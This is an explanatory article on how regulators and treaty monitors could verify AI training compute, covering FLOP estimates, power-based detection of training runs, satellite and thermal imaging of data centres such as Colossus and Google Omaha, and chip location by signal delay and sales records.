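# Verification of AI Computing and Training Runs by External Monitors

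## Computing power, training runs and what an outside monitor must establish

Verification of AI computing means checking, from outside an organisation, what it has done with its AI hardware. The external monitor doing the checking may be a regulator, a treaty body, another government or a research group that works from public data. The operator is whoever runs the computers. Technical papers usually call the monitor the "verifier" and the operator the "prover". A monitor may want to know how many chips an operator has, where they are, whether they are training a new model or only running an existing one, and which developer the work is for. Governments that want to limit, or merely register, the largest AI projects need such checks because the developers most likely to break a rule are also the least likely to report it.

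### Chips, clusters, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network whose abilities depend on numbers called weights, of which there can be hundreds of billions. During training, the developer's software passes data through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats these steps thousands or millions of times. A training run is this whole process from start to finish. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. A single inference takes very little compute compared with a training run, but popular products perform so many that inference accounts for most of the world's AI compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

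Both activities run on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. Operators wire thousands of these chips together into a cluster, which works as a single machine, and house clusters in data centres with heavy power and cooling equipment. The same chips can be used for training or inference, but the pattern of work differs. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, while during inference they handle a shifting mix of separate requests. Several methods for telling the two apart from outside depend on this difference.

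Chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, while anyone can easily copy a dataset or a piece of code without leaving a physical trace. Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on four properties: how easily an outsider can detect it, how easily its holder can deny it to others, how well it can be measured, and how few firms supply it. They rated data, algorithms and finished models "low" on detectability. These ratings are their judgement, but the facts behind them are solid enough. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. The biggest data centres draw more than 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that there were only around 140 of these in 2023.

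Finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts, and an operator might build one underground or inside another industrial site. The developer may not own the building either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

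### Counting the work

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second is a rate, the speed of a chip. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out the standard way to get from hardware to a total:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

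Peak FLOP per second is the top speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60% in language-model training, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size xAI reached in Memphis in July 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second if each chip runs at 40% of its peak of about 10¹⁵. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a training run on this cluster would use roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

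An outside monitor can determine some of these factors much more precisely than others. A monitor with access to the chips can count them. Their peak speed is public, although it about doubles if the developer uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Utilisation is harder to establish. If the monitor knows everything else about the example, but only that utilisation was somewhere in the usual range, the total could be anything from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the low figure is 16 times a legal threshold of 10²⁵, so the uncertainty hardly matters there, but if the threshold were 3 × 10²⁶, utilisation would determine whether the run exceeded it.

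A monitor can make a second estimate from the developer's documents, without hardware data, by multiplying six by the number of weights in active use and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, which would need about 67 days for that much work at 40% utilisation. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the normal length of a large run. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates, so the comparison would not reveal false figures that are consistent with each other.

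Public estimates of who uses how much compute are even rougher. Analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and Google DeepMind's at between 1.0 and 2.5 million. The cluster in the example would be about 6% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, so a large fleet running at full load does not by itself indicate a large training run.

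### The four questions

The idea of using hardware to check compliance with rules on AI training goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model. The paper proposed combining logs kept by the chips with inspections and supply-chain records. It assumed that an operator may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The proposal excluded small training runs and could not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold without the necessary security features.

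*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) framed the problem in a way that later work has tended to adopt. It starts with a declaration in which the operator confidentially states which clusters it owns and what it ran on them. It covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. The monitor must then find out four things.

| Question | Example of a violation | Evidence that bears on it |
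|---|---|---|
| Are the declared uses accurate? | The operator describes a harmless run in place of the real one | Recomputation of samples, chip logs, network taps |
| Do the declared uses obey the rules? | The operator honestly reports a run that used forbidden data | Tests of the declared model, data and code |
| Do declared clusters hide other uses? | A second training run occupies hours reported as idle | Power and other physical measurements, network taps, accounts of chip time |
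| Do undeclared clusters exist? | A data centre, or a scattered stock of chips, is missing from the declaration | Satellite images, chip tracing, sales and customs records, inspections |

Recomputation means running declared work again to see whether the result matches. A network tap is a device that records the data crossing a cable without changing it. Staff testimony can help answer all four questions. The scheme is attractive because satisfactory answers to all four would rule out a large-scale violation by the operator.

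A monitor can establish little with a single instrument. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device is meant to check the accuracy of declarations and detect hidden uses of declared clusters, but undeclared hardware is fully outside the paper's scope. The omission is reasonable, since the device can only be attached to a cable that somebody has already found, but it matters because a cheating operator needs only one way to evade detection. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a system of checks as roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a monitor would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but an undeclared cluster only 20% of the time, a rational cheat builds the undeclared cluster, and the system detects about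 20% of violations. The rule is approximate, since a hidden cluster may cost too much or a cheat may combine small violations of several kinds, but it guards against overrating a system because one of its checks is strong. Monitors also have a lot of hardware to track. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

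*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" as a way to check a declared cluster for hidden uses. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the monitor confirms the entries, and the two then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The 100,000-chip cluster has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million of them, or 3.2%, so a monitor who had confirmed 95% of the register could not rule out a hidden run above the EU's threshold. Ruling out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier, since it would take about a third of the cluster's time. This literature concentrates on large violations partly because small ones fit inside the margin of error.

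### Detection rates and false alarms

No measurement separates permitted from forbidden activity perfectly. The detection rate is the share of real violations that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that it flags by mistake. Most tests produce a score, and the monitor chooses the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted activity. Judging a test requires both rates, because a test that always raised an alarm would have a detection rate of 100%.

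*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that detects at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on simulated power readings and with an operator who makes no attempt to hide. If a monitor applied a test with those rates to 10,000 observations, ten of which contained forbidden training, it would flag nine or ten of the ten, along with about 100 of the 9,990 innocent observations. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, even though the test would be right 99% of the time. If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 80%, the monitor would get eight real alarms and about ten false ones, few enough for an inspectorate to follow up. When violations are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate can therefore matter more than detecting a few more of them.

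The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on the unit it is counted over. Kimpson and colleagues use five-minute observations, or 288 a day, so a 1% rate per observation would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a laboratory study of the current that feeds a single chip, deals with this by requiring more than one suspicious interval before raising an alarm. It reports the number of false alarms that begin per monitored hour and the fraction of time spent in false alarm, which are the figures that would matter to an inspector in practice. Such reporting is new. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that no published study had quantified false alarms for detecting training from power use.

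Some false alarms are systematic. The method of Kimpson and colleagues responds to a regular cycle in the power draw, so permitted work with a similar cycle will trigger it every time. Repeating the measurement does not help, and the monitor needs a different kind of evidence. The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. Baker and colleagues would first request clarification and keep pauses or penalties for later, which makes a fairly sensitive first test tolerable.

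Random spot checks make the monitor's task easier. If an operator has falsified a fraction *p* of its records and the monitor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who has falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are in total. This assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

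### With and without the operator's cooperation

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whose consent they require. Some need no consent from the country under suspicion. Arms control specialists call these national technical means, and for AI they include satellite and thermal images, customs and financial records, energy monitoring, and information from insiders. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the host country's consent. Chips that report their location or how they are used require an agreement with the manufacturers.

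In general, a monitor without cooperation can look for undeclared clusters and estimate their size, but unless it has an informant, it has little evidence of what a cluster is computing. Entering the building does not settle that question either. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorised training run.

Chips already produce telemetry, such as readings of their own power, memory use and activity, but the operator controls the hardware that generates those readings and could falsify them. A monitor still needs the operator's permission to clamp a power meter around the supply cable, but once the meter is installed and secured against tampering, the monitor no longer has to take the operator's word for its readings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore prefer a meter outside the operator's control, even though it records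 far less detail than a sensor on the chip.

Access can also make up for technology that is not ready. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the technical methods they survey need years of development, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments made the political decision to let them in. If an operator has accepted the rules and then refuses access, Shavit compares this to refusing a financial audit and would count it as an indication of guilt. If the operator never agreed to any checks, a refusal reveals nothing, and the monitor has to rely on what it can see from outside.

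## What satellite and aerial images show about data centres

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and most large AI data centres keep their cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A monitor can therefore estimate a site's size without the operator's consent. Epoch AI built a public database this way. It covered 13 American sites when Epoch AI launched it with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and it now lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment.

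### Finding and recognising a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find most of the sites in their database through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. They learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They knew only that some of them were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings on it with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

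Cooling units, backup generators and a substation, seen together, distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, look like plain boxes in neat rows along the walls. A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid, and in the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered in metal frames and cables. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, gives similar guidance and adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. These are rules of thumb, and they vary by country. Chinese substations are often inside a building, and some in the UAE are indoors because of the heat.

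How much an analyst can see depends on resolution, the width of ground each pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was completed. FAS recommends a resolution of 50 centimetres or better for identifying equipment. Counting the small fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 centimetres, and a recent image that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Clouds are also an obstacle in rainy regions.

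FAS doubts that an analyst could find even very large data centres without some idea of where to look, because many of the buildings look too generic. It regards automated searching as mostly conceptual for now, since nobody has shown that software can reliably distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. The success of Epoch AI's method at known sites is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could find a secret data centre.

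### From cooling units to electrical power

Once the researchers have located a site, they count its cooling units and identify the type. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans, while an evaporative cooling tower has a few very large ones. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it can estimate how much heat a unit removes from the unit's type, floor area, and number and size of fans. Two formulas then give the power:

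IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google, and 1.4 for everyone else.

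One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both.

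Cooling capacity alone can be a poor guide to how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the directory entry for the site as of September 2026, puts each of the three completed buildings at 79 MW of IT power, or 237 MW in all. Dividing 210.5 MW by even the largest plausible overhead, 1.2, would give 175 MW for a single building. Spare cooling towers and allowances for hot weather could explain part of the gap. Cleanview's *Omaha*, an entry in a commercial database of building projects, gives some support to the lower figure, listing 87 MW for the first building. A monitor with only the photograph and the formula would probably have overestimated this site's IT power by a factor of two.

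Epoch AI acknowledges that, judging by product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as double or as little as half what its model predicts. The model's predictions were closer when compared with other reference values, such as power figures calculated from a known number of chips, falling between 77% and 118% of those values. This test favours the model, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data. They more cautiously estimate that an IT power figure will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which gives a range of 170 to 330 MW for Omaha.

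Larger errors come from mistaking one type of cooling for another. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of its size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard design because those buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

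Documents can narrow the range of estimates for a site's power. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size their backup power to match the site's peak demand, although backup power is becoming a less reliable guide to demand at the largest sites. For OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, based on sources including company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

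### From electrical power to H100-equivalents

The last step converts power into chips, and chips into computing speed:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed per chip ÷ peak speed of an H100

The overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that surround each AI chip. Epoch AI uses an overhead factor of 1.74 for chips made by companies other than Nvidia. It measures chip speed in 8-bit operations per second, and an H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

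Converting a data centre's power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips it uses, and photographs of a finished building don't show this. If the company has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from separate estimates of what the owner was acquiring at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. At Omaha this assumption largely determines the result. The three buildings have the same estimated power, but Epoch AI puts the first at 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second at 48,000 and the third at 111,000, for a total of 199,000, because newer chips do more work per watt.

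The third building accounts for more than half of that total, and nobody had photographed it in operation. The latest image in the entry dates from mid-May 2026, when a little construction work remained, and Epoch AI assumed that the building opened at the end of June. Epoch AI also gives two different estimates for the two older buildings as of mid-May 2026. The satellite viewer that accompanies the directory lists 108,000 H100-equivalents between them, while the directory entry lists 88,000 for the same estimated power.

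Comparing sites with similar power gives an idea of how much depends on the chips. Like Omaha, the sites in Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* and *Google Papillion* have an estimated 237 MW each. The two Chinese sites in the table, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, have about 170 MW each.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
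| Google Council Bluffs (East) | 237 | 339,000 | 1,430 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Google Papillion | 237 | 101,000 | 430 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

Some of this spread is real, since the sites opened at different times and chips have improved quickly. Some may reflect when Epoch AI last revised each entry. But a wrong guess about the chips could change any of the figures substantially. At Zhangbei, Epoch AI infers that the site uses Nvidia H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The same 169 MW could run about 120,000 H100s, which would have nearly four times the listed computing power. The site would look the same from above with either chip, although this is the difference that a monitor concerned with smuggled chips most needs to detect.

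### Checking a company's announcements

Images provide stronger evidence when the monitor already has a location and a specific claim to check. FAS tried this with a data centre in Ajman, UAE. On 15 October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced the 100 MW facility, with 20 data halls, and said that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports the claim, showing a perimeter with disturbed earth inside it.

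Khazna's next announcement, on 21 April 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete, is less well supported by the images. One from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and a large stretch of bare ground at the eastern end. FAS concludes that the steelwork could not have been complete, but this image was taken 18 days before the claim and cannot by itself show what was standing on the 21st. Later images are stronger evidence against the claim. In late May and June, builders were still covering the foundation layer with what look like concrete slabs, and the metal frame was only nearing completion on 22 August, with part of the eastern end still exposed. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

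Images were also a better guide to the opening date than the company's first estimate. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, which FAS considered unrealistic given the visible progress. By April 2025, the company gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, but a treaty monitor would usually face the opposite problem, because an operator breaking a limit would want its site to look smaller or less advanced than it was. Images can still help, because an operator cannot easily hide a new hall or another row of cooling towers at a site the monitor photographs regularly. Satellite images may also show the inside of a hall, but only during construction. FAS suggests that before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations could reveal how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

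### Estimating the capacity of Colossus

FAS's second case is Colossus, the data centre xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. According to FAS, Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate its power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with the published expected capacity of 300 MW. The estimate doesn't confirm that figure very strongly, since the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom.

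The substations allowed a more precise estimate of the site's power supply. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marking an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. Later images show a third substation about as large as the second, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. It also said that xAI had requested another 150 MW and that another substation was under construction to supply it.

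The inference was right, but it was hardly a blind test. The utility had provided the capacity of the substation used for comparison, and FAS used an image from October 2025, five months after the utility disclosed the second request. The author had also worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study is not an entirely independent check on its methods. A substation also limits only the power a site can draw from the grid, and Colossus had its own gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed more of them than its permits allowed.

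Epoch AI's current entry, *Colossus 1*, lists 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents. The chip numbers come from statements by Elon Musk, the head of xAI, and total 230,000 chips. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of the site's computing power, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. The two companies' figures agree fairly closely, and the images are consistent with both.

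The images recorded changes over time. In September 2025 they showed that xAI had removed some of the chillers and had apparently not yet connected the third substation, so Epoch AI lowered its figure for working capacity from 340 to 268 MW. It restored the higher figure for November onward, when the third substation was due to be supplying power. An image from February 2026 shows the substation connected and the cooling towers running in place of the old chillers.

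### Whether a site is running

A finished building may be empty, and ordinary images provide only indirect evidence that its computers are on. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans. These appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade shows up in more than one place. It also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for cars parked in front. At Zhangbei in December 2025, there was snow in some of the fan openings. Epoch AI inferred that those chillers were off while others were running, since warm air would have melted the snow.

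Often there are no such clues, so the researchers rely on typical construction times. For a campus near Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* dates the opening of each building to about three months after the structure was complete. The assumption is reasonable, but a delay in delivering chips would make this date wrong without changing the outside of the building.

Thermal cameras offer more direct evidence because they record heat, and they also work at night. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared especially promising for finding concealed data centres. Low resolution has been the difficulty for decades, but even coarse images can reveal a large heat source if there are enough of them. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that a data centre in Pando, Uruguay, had created a patch of warmer ground.

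Sharper images are now possible. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre resolution, in which cooling systems and substations stand out by their heat. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, had taken the image earlier, before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026.

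SatVu claims more than this evidence shows. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, it tells investors that changes in heat are "objective, timestamped proof" that a facility has started operating. This is plausible for a large site that the satellite has photographed both before and after it opens. SatVu also says that its monitoring works regardless of weather, which is too strong because thermal infrared does not penetrate thick cloud. FAS is more cautious and lists thermal images of AI data centres as a subject for future research.

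Thermal images also don't show what kind of computing produced the heat. The Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, but it uses a great deal of electricity and has large cooling equipment and substations, so a search for hot buildings with large power supplies would flag it along with the AI data centres. SatVu hopes that a future group of thermal satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. That would be often enough to notice a shutdown, but far too infrequent to detect the once-a-second rhythm of a training run.

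### The objection from Heim and Pilz

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a data centre has, what type they are, or how much power it uses. FAS replies that images are still valuable for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for roughly estimating capacity.

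FAS concedes most of the objection, agreeing that images cannot show the chips. The spread among Google's three 237 MW sites gives an idea of the resulting uncertainty. Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about power capacity, which Epoch AI believes it can usually estimate to within a factor of 1.4. Power consumption is harder to estimate, because Epoch AI's average of 60–80% of capacity for the data centres it covers is only a general figure, and a photograph of a cooling tower does not show how heavily it is being used.

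Images are also poor at showing who uses a site, so Epoch AI marks some of the owners and users it lists as "speculative". A satellite photographed Colossus 1 on 15 June 2026, after Anthropic had agreed to take over its computing power. Epoch AI found no major changes since February apart from some solar panels. Anthropic was probably using the computers by then, but the image did not show the change of user.

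Satellite images are more defensible as a tool for planning inspections and checking what states have declared. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency already use them this way, a precedent that Wasil and colleagues cite. Baker and colleagues likewise expect images to work best when inspectors can follow up on a suspicious site.

### How much of the world's compute the images cover

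When the database launched in November 2025, its 13 sites held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the computing power at the listed sites and the world total are both estimates.

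These percentages are not detection rates, because Epoch AI chooses which sites to study. It gives priority to the largest and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so many of the missing sites are ones it has not yet studied. The operators of the listed sites were also not trying to hide them, and many had announced their plans and applied for permits.

China is the most obvious gap in Epoch AI's data. Only three of the 86 sites listed in September 2026 were Chinese, according to *The Build-out*, Globaia's visualisation of the data. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where companies are building. Satellites photograph both China and the United States, so researchers probably lack the news reports, permits and company statements that would tell them where to look in China. A government with its own intelligence sources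 might find considerably more sites there.

A large secret site would still need a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that the power lines would reveal it, since even public images show the lines serving aluminium smelters, which need comparable amounts of power. It adds that probably no large data centre currently runs on buried lines. A data centre inside an existing industrial site would be harder to rule out, because the site's original use could explain the power lines and heat. The proposal suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that none had become a data centre. Colossus 1 occupies a building that once belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. xAI was not trying to conceal the conversion, and the equipment it added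 outside made the building's new purpose obvious.

Small data centres are harder to identify from above. They may occupy part of an office block or factory, with chillers and electrical equipment indoors, and the outside of a building shared by several companies does not show how much of it is used for AI. FAS limits its guidance to data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. A developer could also deliberately split its training among them.

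In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic about what satellites can detect. Citing earlier work, they put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and say that satellites might miss smaller sites. But they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a treaty's enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. Even a site of 10,000 H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, though it would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶.

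## Locating chips through signal timing, inspections and sales records

A monitor may be able to track chips after the manufacturer sells them, even though satellites cannot pick out a few thousand chips in an ordinary building. Such tracking already matters for American export controls, which restrict the countries that may receive advanced AI chips and so depend on someone noticing when a buyer diverts chips to a forbidden destination. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls do not provide a way to detect diversion. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe several methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

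### Estimating location from delay

One method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. The monitor runs a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server checks the signature and notes how long the answer took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

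A 10 ms round trip allows at most 5 ms in each direction, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If these factors took up 4 of the 10 ms, the chip would be within 600 km. The monitor usually cannot tell how much time they took, so it has to use the 1,000 km limit.

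Extra delay can only raise the upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If a slow network or a deliberate detour adds 20 ms to the same exchange, the round trip takes 30 ms and the limit becomes 3,000 km. The chip is still within that limit, but the monitor learns less, because a chip in the building next to the server could produce the same result. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. For example, a slow answer to a server in Beijing would not show that a chip was outside China. The owner has to show that the chip is close to a server in an approved place, so an honest owner has no reason to slow the answer down.

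The reply time needed to rule out a country depends on how far the server is from that country. Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a 1.5 ms reply to a server there would not rule out China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of servers near countries where the risk of diversion is high. With several servers, the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap.

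They also warn that private fibre lines and other fast connections could make a chip look closer than it is. This is a serious problem if the monitor converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds, but much less of one if it uses a strict physical limit. Even if the monitor assumed that signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, a 10 ms round trip to Singapore would put the chip within 1,500 km of the city, still well short of Hainan.

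The secret key is a weaker point, because the calculation locates whatever holds the key. If someone copied the key out of the chip, a computer beside the server could answer for a chip on another continent. Forwarding the message to the real chip would not work, since the extra distance would add a measurable delay. The method therefore assumes that the key never leaves the chip and that the manufacturer's records match each key to the right chip. It also assumes that the servers report the measured times accurately, since anyone who controlled a server could falsify them.

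*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, and need not be unbreakable. This standard is sensible, but it works only if someone physically examines some of the chips, because a server hundreds of kilometres away cannot detect a broken seal.

The test also requires the chip to be installed, switched on and connected, so a chip that disappears during shipping never responds. A monitor with a list of chips that should respond could investigate those that don't, but many would have innocent explanations. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the data centre replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million exported chips would stop responding each year because of faults.

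The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

### Sales records and a register of chips

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them and others through distributors or server builders, such as Dell and Super Micro. The distributors usually sell to resellers, including many small ones around the world. An auditor can take a random sample of chips and trace each one through this chain. The auditor first compares the export licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use, then checks whether the carrier's tracking data, shipping documents and warehouse records show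 the same goods arriving at the same place.

Companies can forge these documents or conceal who owns the buyer. Under American rules, Nvidia and the server builders are generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless they knew of its plans, although they may not ignore obvious warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and expect them to catch only offenders of low to moderate sophistication. They think the checks are most practical for confirming that American companies are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

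A central register listing the serial number and current owner of every exported chip would be more useful, because the monitor could use it to compare reports from different companies and choose chips to inspect. It would also help the monitor determine whether undeclared clusters exist, which is the hardest question it faces. If the register listed a million exported chips and the monitor could locate 990,000 of them, hidden clusters could contain at most 10,000 of these chips. That is still enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, but it is a far tighter limit than any satellite search can give.

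The register would be hard to keep accurate because chips are resold abroad. Resellers would have to report each sale, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government would cooperate. The register would also omit chips exported before it existed or made outside the American supply chain, unless somebody added them.

### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

Before an on-site inspection, the operator supplies its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan showing where the equipment is, and delivery records. Inspectors then pick a random sample of serial numbers, find those chips, photograph them and report any discrepancies.

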